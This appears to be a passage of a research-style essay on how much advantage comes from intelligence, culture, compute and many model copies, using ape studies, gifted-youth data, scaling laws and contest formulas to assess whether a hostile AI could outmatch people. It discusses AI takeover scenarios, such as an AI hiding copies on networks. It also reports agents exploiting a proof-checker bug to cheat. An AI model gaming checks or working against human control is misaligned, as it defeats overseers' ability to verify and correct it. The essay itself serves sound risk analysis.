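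Culture cannot be the whole explanation either, because chimpanzees raised among humans don't acquire human culture. Something about the human brain makes it able to absorb a culture. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words.

Brains and culture probably grew together. On one hypothesis, individuals who were better at learning from others gained more from the available skills. This favoured larger brains, which could hold more skills, and having more skills to learn favoured still better learners. A rival hypothesis is that brains grew in a race to outwit other members of the group. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested the cultural hypothesis in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are sociable in the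 wild and Bornean ones are more solitary, so if the hypothesis is right, the Sumatrans should have evolved to be better at solving problems, even when they work alone. The Sumatrans did solve problems better, although a comparison of only two species leaves room for other explanations.

A more recent proposal traces the original difference to infancy. According to *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025), young chimpanzees can soon move around and explore, while human babies are alert but nearly immobile for months, so they watch their caregivers. If this is right, part of what separates us from apes is a habit of attention that didn't need a larger brain.

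These accounts lead to different expectations about AI. A large language model trains on an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts out with much of the culture that chimpanzees lack. If brain size explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, then enlarging such a model well beyond the equivalent of a human brain should let it solve problems that no group of people could solve, even if it learned from the same writing. If culture explains most of the difference, the decisive step was becoming able to accumulate knowledge, and a model trained on that knowledge has already benefited from that step. A larger model might learn existing knowledge more thoroughly, but it would have to add new knowledge as people do, by experiment and argument, and the number of copies at work would matter more than the size of each.

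The cultural account still gives reason for concern, because it implies that a modest improvement in how minds learn from each other once turned an unremarkable ape into the dominant species. If copies of an AI could pool what they learned, the improvement might be just as large, and people might find the group's work as hard to match as chimpanzees find ours.

An animal with a chimpanzee's brain and human culture, or the reverse, would help separate the effects of brains from those of culture. Viki, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, is about as close as anyone has come. AI developers can run a cleaner test because they can change a model's size while keeping its training text the same.

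### What higher ability buys people

Comparing people within one country holds culture roughly constant, and researchers have followed very large numbers of people in this way. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the 1970s, identifies children with exceptional test scores and tracks them for decades. Most of them took the SAT, a university entrance exam, by age 13, several years earlier than usual.

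*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* covers 1,037 males and 613 females in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The whole group had published 7,572 refereed articles, an average of between four and five each. These rates are very high for any group chosen by a single test in childhood, although more than nine in ten held neither kind of position.

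Differences within the top group mattered too. By age 33, half of those with the highest early scores had earned a doctorate, compared with 30% of those who had scored closer to 500 and 1% of Americans in general (Medical Xpress, 2007). The small gap between 30% and 50% is poor evidence of diminishing returns, because people seldom earn more than one doctorate, however able they are.

Patents and publications can reveal differences among high scorers that degrees do not. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. Among people with the same level of degree, those who had scored higher at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so level of degree does not fully explain their advantage.

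*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 participants who had scored in the top 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, on a test taken before the age of 13 with 586 graduate students from leading programmes. The two groups had about equally successful careers. This is a striking result for a test taken so young, but it also suggests that the advantage of an extreme score is limited, because the graduate students had reached their programmes by the usual mixture of talent and hard work.

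All these participants were unusually able, so the study cannot show how returns change over the whole range of ability. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. It used four representative samples from the United States and Britain, with a total of 48,558 people. For each outcome, it measured how much of the variation a straight line could account for and how much more a curve could.

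Straight lines accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, depending on the outcome. Allowing the lines to curve added about 0.1%. For most outcomes where ability helped at all, an extra point therefore helped about as much near the top as in the middle. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) similarly found little consistent support for a threshold in creativity, and notes that several of the studies that reported one had small samples. But the link between ability and creativity is weak. The paper cites a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and scientific achievement, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation.

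### Top earners and chief executives

Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, and *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the scores of 59,000 of them to their later earnings. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 to 3% (Linköping University, 2023). One explanation the researchers offered is that "luck probably plays a major role here", along with social background (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

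The result is easy to misread because the average ability of top earners doesn't show how much very able people earn on average. In a hypothetical town of 100 clever people and 900 ordinary ones, half of the clever people and a tenth of the ordinary ones get good jobs, so 50 of the 140 people with good jobs are clever, or 36%. Fortunes in the town depend mostly on luck. A clever person has a 2% chance of making one and an ordinary person has a 1% chance, so about 2 of the 11 rich people are clever, or 18%. The rich are less clever on average than the people with good jobs, but being clever doubles the chance of getting rich.

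The plateau may not exist everywhere, either. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish records of 476,000 men tested by the army. The Finnish curve looks almost the same as the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners. Above that it gets steeper, and 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest of the army's nine score bands. Terviö calls his paper a very preliminary draft and cannot explain the difference between the countries. He also cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. The returns seem to rise towards the top of the range, at least for invention.

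Chief executives' work is closer than most to the planning and persuading that a hostile AI would have to do. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 8% for noncognitive ability, the army psychologists' rating of qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. He was in the top 5% on a combined measure of these two traits and height, each weighted by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive.

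His pay was in the top 0.1%. More than a hundred times as many men with a combination of traits at least as good worked in management but did not run a large company. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies receive. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, cite such findings to support their view that long-term planning rewards intelligence less than other work does.

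Another reading is that companies would like cleverer chief executives but cannot find people who also have the other qualities they need. Few people in the top 0.1% for cognitive ability are also exceptionally calm, persuasive and willing to spend twenty years working their way up a company. Pay rose with the traits almost in a straight line, so even here there is no sign of a point beyond which more ability is useless. Developers might be able to train an AI to have the missing qualities. If they could not, the AI might be brilliant at the work it was given but poor at conspiring.

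### How far the human range can be extended

A linear relationship between intelligence and outcomes across the human range is little basis for predicting what happens beyond it. The most and least able people in these studies belong to one species and have brains of the same design. The gap between an IQ of 100 and an IQ of 145 is enormous by the standards of a school, but it may be tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees.

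The scale is also a problem, as it is with Elo ratings. An IQ score is a rank that psychologists convert into a number so that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 145 means that about one person in 740 does better, not that the person can think 1.45 times as well as average. The straight lines that Brown, Wai and Chabris found would curve if psychologists spaced the scores differently. Their result is good evidence against a point in the human range where ability stops helping, but it doesn't show whether returns to some underlying amount of intelligence are diminishing.

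Limited time also restricts how much people can earn from their ability. A gifted surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, whereas developers can copy a gifted AI. Wages also leave out much of what ability achieves for other people. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* repeats an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved over 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water. The estimate credits each discovery entirely to its discoverers, though others would presumably have made most of the discoveries a few years later. Even a small fraction of those lives would be worth far more than the scientists were paid.

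### Raising one person or everybody

The economist Garett Jones thinks that studies of individuals miss most of the effect of intelligence. In his book *Hive Mind* (2015), he reports that people with higher test scores earn a little more than their neighbours, while countries with higher average scores tend to be much richer than other countries.

Jones suggests several reasons. People with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more readily and support policies that help markets work. They can also take on products that a single mistake would ruin. A simple calculation shows why this last reason could matter so much. Suppose a product takes ten workers to make, each worker does their step correctly 90% of the time, and one mistake spoils the product. About 35% of the products will work. If one worker improves to 99%, the figure rises to 38%, so someone studying individual workers would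 conclude that ability brings a modest return. If all ten improve to 99%, the figure rises to 90%. The group then makes about 2.6 times as many working products as before, though each worker's improvement alone would add only a tenth.

If the same holds for AI, studies of gifted people would understate what a large group of gifted machines could do. A gifted person still depends on ordinary colleagues and institutions, but an AI company that replaced one model with a better one could raise the ability of a million AI workers on the same day, including those who check the others' work.

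The comparison between nations is much weaker evidence than the comparison between individuals. Rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, so wealth must cause some of the link between the two. Good government could also raise both wealth and scores. The averages for many poor countries come from small or unrepresentative samples. A country's most able people may also matter more than its average. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* describes research in which the most able 5% of a population had a disproportionate influence on its innovation and GDP. If so, a small number of excellent AI systems might achieve most of what a million could.

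## Experiments with more computing and more copies

AI developers can run two experiments that are impossible with people, and measure the results. The first is to give one model more computing power, by making it larger, training it for longer or letting it work longer on each question. The second is to run many copies of the same model. Both approaches have diminishing returns on most measures, but on the hardest problems the evidence so far suggests that improving the model helps more than copying it.

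### More computing for one model

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula for the loss of a well-designed training run:

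L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.7 is irreducible error, because writers could have continued their sentences in several ways and no reader could always guess which. The other term is the removable loss. It follows a power law, so multiplying C by a given factor always divides it by the same number.

| Operations in training | Removable loss | Total loss | Equally likely tokens |
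|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 6.0 |
| 10^28 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.70 | 5.5 |

The last column converts the loss into an equivalent number of equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.12 is about the same uncertainty as a choice between 8.3 such tokens. The first hundredfold increase in the table lowers this number by 1.6, and the third lowers it by only 0.3.

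Older fields show a similar pattern. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They attribute half or more of the improvement in each to computing power and the changes in algorithms needed to use it. But steady improvement took exponential growth in computing, at between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. At those rates, computing grows between 25-fold and nearly 8,000-fold in a decade. Each unit of computing had only a tiny effect, but falling prices made so many units affordable.

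Board games allow a cleaner experiment. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs of many sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Between very weak and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. That is about 150 points per doubling, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute should win about 70% of their games.

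These returns are logarithmic in rating points but slightly better than proportional in odds of winning. Ten times the computing gave a lead of 500 points, which means odds of about 18 to 1. The gains stopped when the programs reached perfect play, and each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computing needed to get there by about seven.

Developers can also use more computing after training by letting a model think longer before it answers. Jones found that ten times the training could replace about fifteen times the computing during play. But the gains from longer thinking seem to stop sooner than the gains from more training. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that ratings in such games level off as thinking time grows, and Genewein and colleagues say that today's language models reach a plateau relatively quickly.

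Exam scores make the returns look worse. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and finds that tenfold increases now add only one or two percentage points. The curve levels off near 95%, but scores on any test with a maximum will eventually level off, however quickly the underlying ability is rising.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest looking at the error rate instead. On the usual curve, halving it takes about 90 times as much computing in training. Two such increases would raise an exam score from 90% to 95%, then to 97.5%. These gains seem small, but they matter more in a long task where one mistake ruins the result. If each step has a chance ε of going wrong, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about seven steps with a 10% error rate, 14 with 5%, and 27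 with 2.5%. So 90 times as much computing roughly doubles the length of task that a model has an even chance of finishing.

This is still a poor return, but AI has improved at long tasks faster than the text-prediction curve implied. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra machines, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the length of task AI can complete should double about every two years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025, and a shorter one more recently. One likely reason for the difference is that developers now train models by trial and error on tasks as well as on text.

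### How long a leader keeps its edge

If each increase in computing improves AI less than the last, competitors with small budgets ought to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues model this with two developers who each start with $1,000. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer keeps its spending at $1,000 forever. Better hardware and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys for both developers by about 3.9 a year.

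In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as its rival, but its advantage has shrunk to 0.09. The gap in exam scores between the best models and the best cheap ones has narrowed quickly, which gives this prediction some support. When they compared models by size instead of price, the results were inconclusive.

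A small difference in loss can still come with a large difference in ability. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learned arithmetic would reduce its average loss only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their argument may fail in adversarial settings, where each side looks for situations that the other handles badly.

The later paper by Fogelson and colleagues, which shares authors with the first, finds that the conclusion depends on the measure used. For any measure with a ceiling, the gap between the two developers eventually disappears. For a measure without one, the gap usually persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, which is an extremely slow rate. Elo ratings grow much faster than this for as long as more computing keeps raising them. If each tenfold increase in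 computing adds 500 points, the leader in the example would extend its lead by nearly 280 points every year until it approached perfect play.

Chess shows both outcomes. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so for anyone who only wants to beat people, the expensive engines have lost their advantage. They have kept it for anyone who wants to beat other engines. A defender against a hostile AI could be in either position. If the job is to fix a known flaw in some software, a cheap model may soon be good enough. If the job is to outwit an opponent that keeps improving, the leader's edge could last for as long as it outspends everybody else. (Even a tiny edge is worth having if the winner takes everything.)

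### What a thousand attempts buy

Running more copies of a model is cheaper than building a better one because it requires no new research or training. The simplest way to use the copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is, as before, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. With *p* = 0.0000001, even ten thousand attempts have only a 0.1% chance. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/*p* attempts, which is 693 for the first problem and about 7 million for the second. A few failed attempts at each problem would not show which one is harder.

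In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts help models solve problems. In one test, an inexpensive model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults on its first attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Those models are now obsolete, but the result is still interesting because success rose much more gradually with additional attempts than the formula suggests for problems of equal difficulty.

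Fogelson and colleagues describe the usual shape with the equation log(success rate) = *ak*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the results. The table uses invented values, *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.3, and compares the resulting success rates with those on a test where every problem is equally hard.

| Attempts at each problem | Solved if all are equally hard | Solved with mixed difficulty |
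|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 77% | 37% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

Real tests mix easy and hard problems. The first attempts solve the easy ones, and later attempts increasingly go to problems where *p* is tiny. The average success rate on a test is therefore a poor predictor of how many problems additional copies would solve. If a model has a 1% chance on every problem, a thousand copies will solve nearly all of them. If it has a 2% chance on half of the problems and none on the rest, the average is still 1%, but no number of copies will solve more than half.

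The second case is a worry because copies of one model have the same training and so the same misconceptions. Developers can vary the instructions and add some randomness, but this helps only if the model produces the right idea at least occasionally.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Someone also has to identify which attempt succeeded. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts then produce, on average, one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check. About 91% of the accepted answers are wrong, and making a million attempts doesn't change that share. The checker's rate of false approvals has to be well below *p* for the result to be trustworthy, so harder problems, where *p* is lower, need more accurate checking.

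Some fields have excellent ways to check answers. A programmer can run tests, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. Elsewhere, developers often let the copies vote. Voting works well when errors are independent and each copy is more likely to be right than wrong. If each copy is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong.

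When Brown and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to a small model, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from around 80% with 100 attempts per problem to over 95% with 10,000. The most common answer was right only about 40% of the time, and the extra attempts barely changed this. The model was producing the right answers but had no good way to pick them out.

Many copies will also find flaws in a checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages) tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned the trick and used it too. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott,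 but they had no way to stop the cheating.

### Work that has to happen in order

Repeated attempts can all run at the same time, but most large projects contain some work that cannot. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the gain from adding processors. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* workers divide the rest perfectly, the project runs faster by a factor of

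1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

| Share that must happen in sequence | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence, going from 1,000 workers to a million adds almost no speed. A speed superintelligence would do better than a collective one if the sequential work were thinking, since it would do that part faster too. If the work were waiting for cells to grow, neither would gain much. The same difficulty arises when AI systems that are improving AI have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of computers.

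Amdahl's law is about time and assumes that workers make no mistakes. If they do make mistakes, it also matters when the steps of a sequential task are checked. Consider a task of 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of success. The chance of completing it without a mistake is about 0.004%, so an even chance of at least one clean run takes about 16,000 copies and 16 million steps. If a reliable checker looks at every step and allows one independent second try, the error rate per step falls to 0.01%, and a single team finishes the task 90% of the time with little more than 1,000 steps. A company that could check intermediate results would therefore get far more from its copies than one that could check only the final result.

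### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task, discuss it and correct each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Yubin Kim and colleagues, is one of the more careful attempts to measure whether this helps. In the December 2025 version, they tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, giving each similar tools and budgets. The arrangements included a single agent, separate agents that never communicated, a team with a coordinator and a team of equals that debated.

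The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where different agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent. In web search, a team of equals did 9% better than one agent, and a team with a coordinator did hardly better. The planning task was set in a game where players combine materials into tools, so every action changes what is available for the next. Every kind of team did worse on this task than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

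When total computing is fixed, messages between agents use up computing that a single agent could have used for thinking. Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little, or hurt performance, once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Mistakes multiplied most among agents that never communicated, and a coordinator contained many of those mistakes.

More favourable results often come from teams that use more computing. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal test of research questions. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The team may have been mainly a convenient way to use more computing on a question.

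The philosophers of science Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) are more hopeful about teams. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, they argue that AI breakthroughs will come from diverse groups. They cite the long dispute over stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept working on bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a group with varied methods can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because one member can continue where another gets stuck.

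This argument supports variety much more strongly than it supports copying. A thousand copies of the same researcher in 1960 would presumably all have worked on acid. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that today's teams of agents are less diverse than they would like. The diversity also may not have to come from separate minds. Katja Grace suggested that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. The philosophers reply that caution and boldness are hard to combine in one investigator. That is true of people, but a developer could instruct the same model to be cautious on one attempt and bold on the next.

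### One larger model or many smaller ones

These experiments don't establish how a company should spend a fixed sum. That requires comparing a larger model with many runs of a smaller one at equal cost, which few researchers have done.

Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by their inexpensive model fixed more software faults than one attempt by either of two leading models, for less than a third of the price. With equal computing, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) produced at least one right answer to more mathematics problems than a model with 70 billion. But on difficult programming contests, the larger model almost always did better with the same amount of computing.

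Another study from 2024 suggests why. Charlie Snell and colleagues let a small model make many attempts and revisions, and compared it with a model about 14 times as large using the same total computing. On questions that the small model sometimes got right, the extra attempts and revisions could beat the larger model. On the hardest questions, spending the computing on training generally worked better. We would expect this from the formula for repeated attempts. If a larger model raises *p* from 10% to 20%, two attempts by the small model do nearly as well as one by the larger model. But if it raises *p* from one in 10 million to one in a thousand, the small model needs about 10,000 attempts to match it.

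Both studies used problems with known answers and models that are now weak. Unsolved problems would be a harder test, but the result could be difficult to interpret. Suppose a model solved 3 of 100 open problems on a fixed budget and 7 after many more attempts. The extra attempts would have more than doubled the number of solutions but still left 93 problems unsolved.

The result doesn't show whether those 93 problems needed a thousand times as many attempts or a better model, so we can't assume that *p* is hopelessly small for them. Comparing the model on an enormous budget with its successor on a small one would be more informative.

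The best-known human version of this experiment took place in 1999, when Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, discussing each move for a day and then playing the one with the most votes. If a typical voter was rated 1,500, the Elo formula predicts that the voter would score about one point in 2,400 games against Kasparov, who was rated 2,851. Kasparov won, but the game was extremely hard for him and lasted 62 moves over four months.

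So numbers and time made up for most of an enormous gap in ability, though it is hard to tell how much was due to numbers. The World had strong young players as advisers, and many participants used chess programs. Kasparov also had advantages, since he played white and his opponents debated their plans on a public forum. The best ideas came from a few strong analysts, while the others mainly checked variations and recognised good suggestions. Fifty thousand copies of the typical voter, without stronger players to advise them, would probably have lost much sooner.

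### When many machines make one mind

A company that wants a larger model instead of more copies needs fast connections as well as more machines. A model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before. If the model is spread over many machines, they have to exchange these outputs constantly.

Suppose a model with 100 layers runs across several machines that must exchange results once per layer. Within a data centre, each exchange might take 10 microseconds, adding 1 millisecond per token. Between continents, each exchange takes about a tenth of a second, adding 10 seconds per token. Giving each of ten machines ten consecutive layers would cut this to about one second, which is still very slow. Separate copies of the model avoid these delays because each can work for a day and then send its conclusions in a few kilobytes of text.

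Training is harder still. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending an update of that size over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, and a training run involves many thousands of updates. Researchers can reduce the burden by compressing updates or exchanging them less often. But an AI that spread to a million ordinary computers around the world would mostly gain copies, whereas the owner of a large data centre could choose between more copies and a larger model. Genewein and colleagues warn that even in a data centre, moving data between chips can end up taking longer than the calculations.

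Better communication also makes teams more effective. Human organisations have many layers of management partly because people communicate so slowly, and Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could almost literally talk to every employee. Identical copies of an AI could also share the changes each makes to its parameters as it learns. That would be closer to pooled learning, which human institutions lack, than to faster messaging.

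The number of copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues consider what happens if AI reaches human level and then stops getting better, while effective computing keeps growing tenfold a year. They get the tenfold figure by multiplying three annual growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for better algorithms. If the first such AI is so expensive that only 1,000 copies can run, there will be 10,000 a year later and 100 million after five years. The same computing could instead run a million copies at a hundred times the speed.

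*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates faster growth, with AI's total cognitive labour increasing 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI labour equivalent to that of a thousand workers would match that of nearly ten billion after five years. At threefold growth a year, it would match that of 243,000. Nobody knows how long any of these rates could last, since they depend on investment, energy and chip production.

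Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would not amount to superintelligence. That seems reasonable under their definition, which compares an AI with tens of thousands of experts, but it does not settle whether such a workforce would differ from people in kind. If each attempt at a problem had a one in 10 million chance of success, a hundred million independent attempts would almost certainly solve it, provided that somebody could recognise the solution. If the chance per attempt were one in a trillion, the same number of attempts would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of solving it.

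That calculation assumes that the copies guess in isolation, and a well-organised workforce might do far better because its members could build on each other's partial results. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws" relating a group's ability to its size, its organisation and the type of task. They also want to know when adding copies brings more intelligence per unit of computing than using a larger model. Existing experiments on teams mostly involve a handful of agents, so forecasting what a hundred million copies could do requires extrapolating by a factor of more than a million.

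## Models and records of how advantage scales in conflict

An AI could be far better at thinking than its opponents and still lose, because they would have more of everything else. How likely it is to lose depends on how steeply the chance of winning rises with an advantage. Economists use a standard formula for this, the contest success function. If two sides commit resources *x* and *y* to a contest, the first side wins with probability

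p = x^s / (x^s + y^s)

The odds of winning are then (*x*/*y*)^*s*, so the *contest exponent* *s* determines how much an advantage is worth.

| Advantage in resources | Chance of winning, *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 times | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 times | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

A low exponent helps whichever side has less. An AI with a thousandth of its opponents' resources would win about 3% of the time at *s* = 0.5, but only about once in a million at *s* = 2. If *x* and *y* stand for ability instead, a low exponent would hurt the AI, because its lead in thinking would do little to raise its chance of winning. The exponents for ability, computing, money and soldiers may differ, so we can't interpret a value of *s* without knowing which of these it applies to.

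### Ratios and differences

Gordon Tullock used the formula to study lobbying, in which companies spend money to win favours from a government. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and rivalries between siblings have the same structure. If *s* is 1 or less, each further unit of resources adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If *s* is greater than 1, returns increase at first and then diminish. With *s* = 2 and an opponent who commits 100 units, returns start to diminish at about 58 units, where the chance of winning is 25%.

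Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya reviewed the foundations of contest formulas and found that this one follows from several starting points, including assumptions about luck and lists of properties such a formula should have. The value of *s* still has to come from evidence.

Hirshleifer also proposed a rival formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

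*k* has the same role as *s*. With *k* = 0.04, a side with 100 units beats a side with 50 about 88% of the time, and a side with 1,000 units has the same chance against one with 950. Under the ratio formula with *s* = 1, the chances would be 67% and 51%.

The formulas also give different results for a side that commits nothing. Under the ratio formula, it loses everything to any opponent who makes the slightest effort. Under the difference formula, it keeps a small chance of winning, or a small share of the prize, so committing nothing can make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, while the other commits none and still keeps nearly 7% of the prize. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, found that with any number of rivals, at most one makes an effort unless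 luck plays only a small part.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit open battlefields where everyone has full information and weapons never wear out. He thought the difference formula would suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. A conflict between people and an AI would probably have many refuges, since people could retreat from computer networks and an AI could hide copies of itself on them.

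### From Elo ratings to the exponent

Games provide the cleanest measurements of *s*, because a lead of *D* Elo points means odds of 10^(*D*/400). Suppose that each doubling of computing adds *d* points. A player with 2^*n* times its opponent's computing then leads by *nd* points, which gives odds of 10^(*nd*/400). The contest formula gives odds of 2^(*ns*). The two are equal when

s = d / (400 × log₁₀ 2) ≈ d / 120

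If a program gains 60 points each time its computing doubles, its odds of winning grow as the square root of its computing. If it gains 120 points, the odds grow in direct proportion to its computing.

Elo's formula uses the difference between ratings, but when ratings rise with the logarithm of computing, a difference in ratings corresponds to a ratio of computing. This connects Hirshleifer's two formulas. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, drew the same connection for programs that had learned Connect Four and Pentago, another board game, and found similar exponents in the two games.

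Hex programs gain about 150 rating points each time their training compute doubles, so for them *s* is about 1.25. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that this gain is the same on every board size tested. Programs need more compute on larger boards to start improving and to reach perfect play, but between those points a larger board doesn't reduce the rating gained from extra compute.

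Computing used during a game seems to help slightly less than computing used in training. In Hex, fifteen times the thinking has about the same effect as ten times the training, which implies an exponent of about 1.06 before the gains level off. Chess programmers often quote gains of 50 to 70 Elo points for each doubling of thinking time, which would mean an exponent of 0.4 to 0.6. Against an opponent who already plays perfectly, the exponent is zero.

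Advantage grows more slowly than computing in chess, according to the programmers' figures, but in Hex this happens only once the players are close to perfect, so the measurements don't support a general rule.

### A contest of random numbers

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) offers a toy model that might explain the Hex result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. In general, a player with *x* units of computing beats a player with *y* units with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), which is the contest formula with *s* = 1.

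Jones suggests that each Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing, and that the program with the better strategy wins. Under this model, a program with twice its opponent's computing would win 67% of the time, close to the 70% implied by the measured exponent of 1.25. On the evidence so far, Jones treats the match as a coincidence.

The toy model shows that diminishing returns in quality can be a very poor guide to who wins. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1. The best of 10 draws is about 0.91 on average, and the best of 100 is about 0.99. Ten times the computing improves the best idea by only 9%, but the player with 100 draws wins 91% of the contests against the player with 10.

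It also assumes that both players draw from the same range. If a better mind's ideas instead range from 0 to 1.1 while everyone else's stop at 1, each draw gives it a 9% chance of an idea better than any its rivals could have, however many rivals there are. With 50 draws, it has a 99% chance of at least one such idea. So a slightly wider range is enough to turn a difference in scale into a difference in kind.

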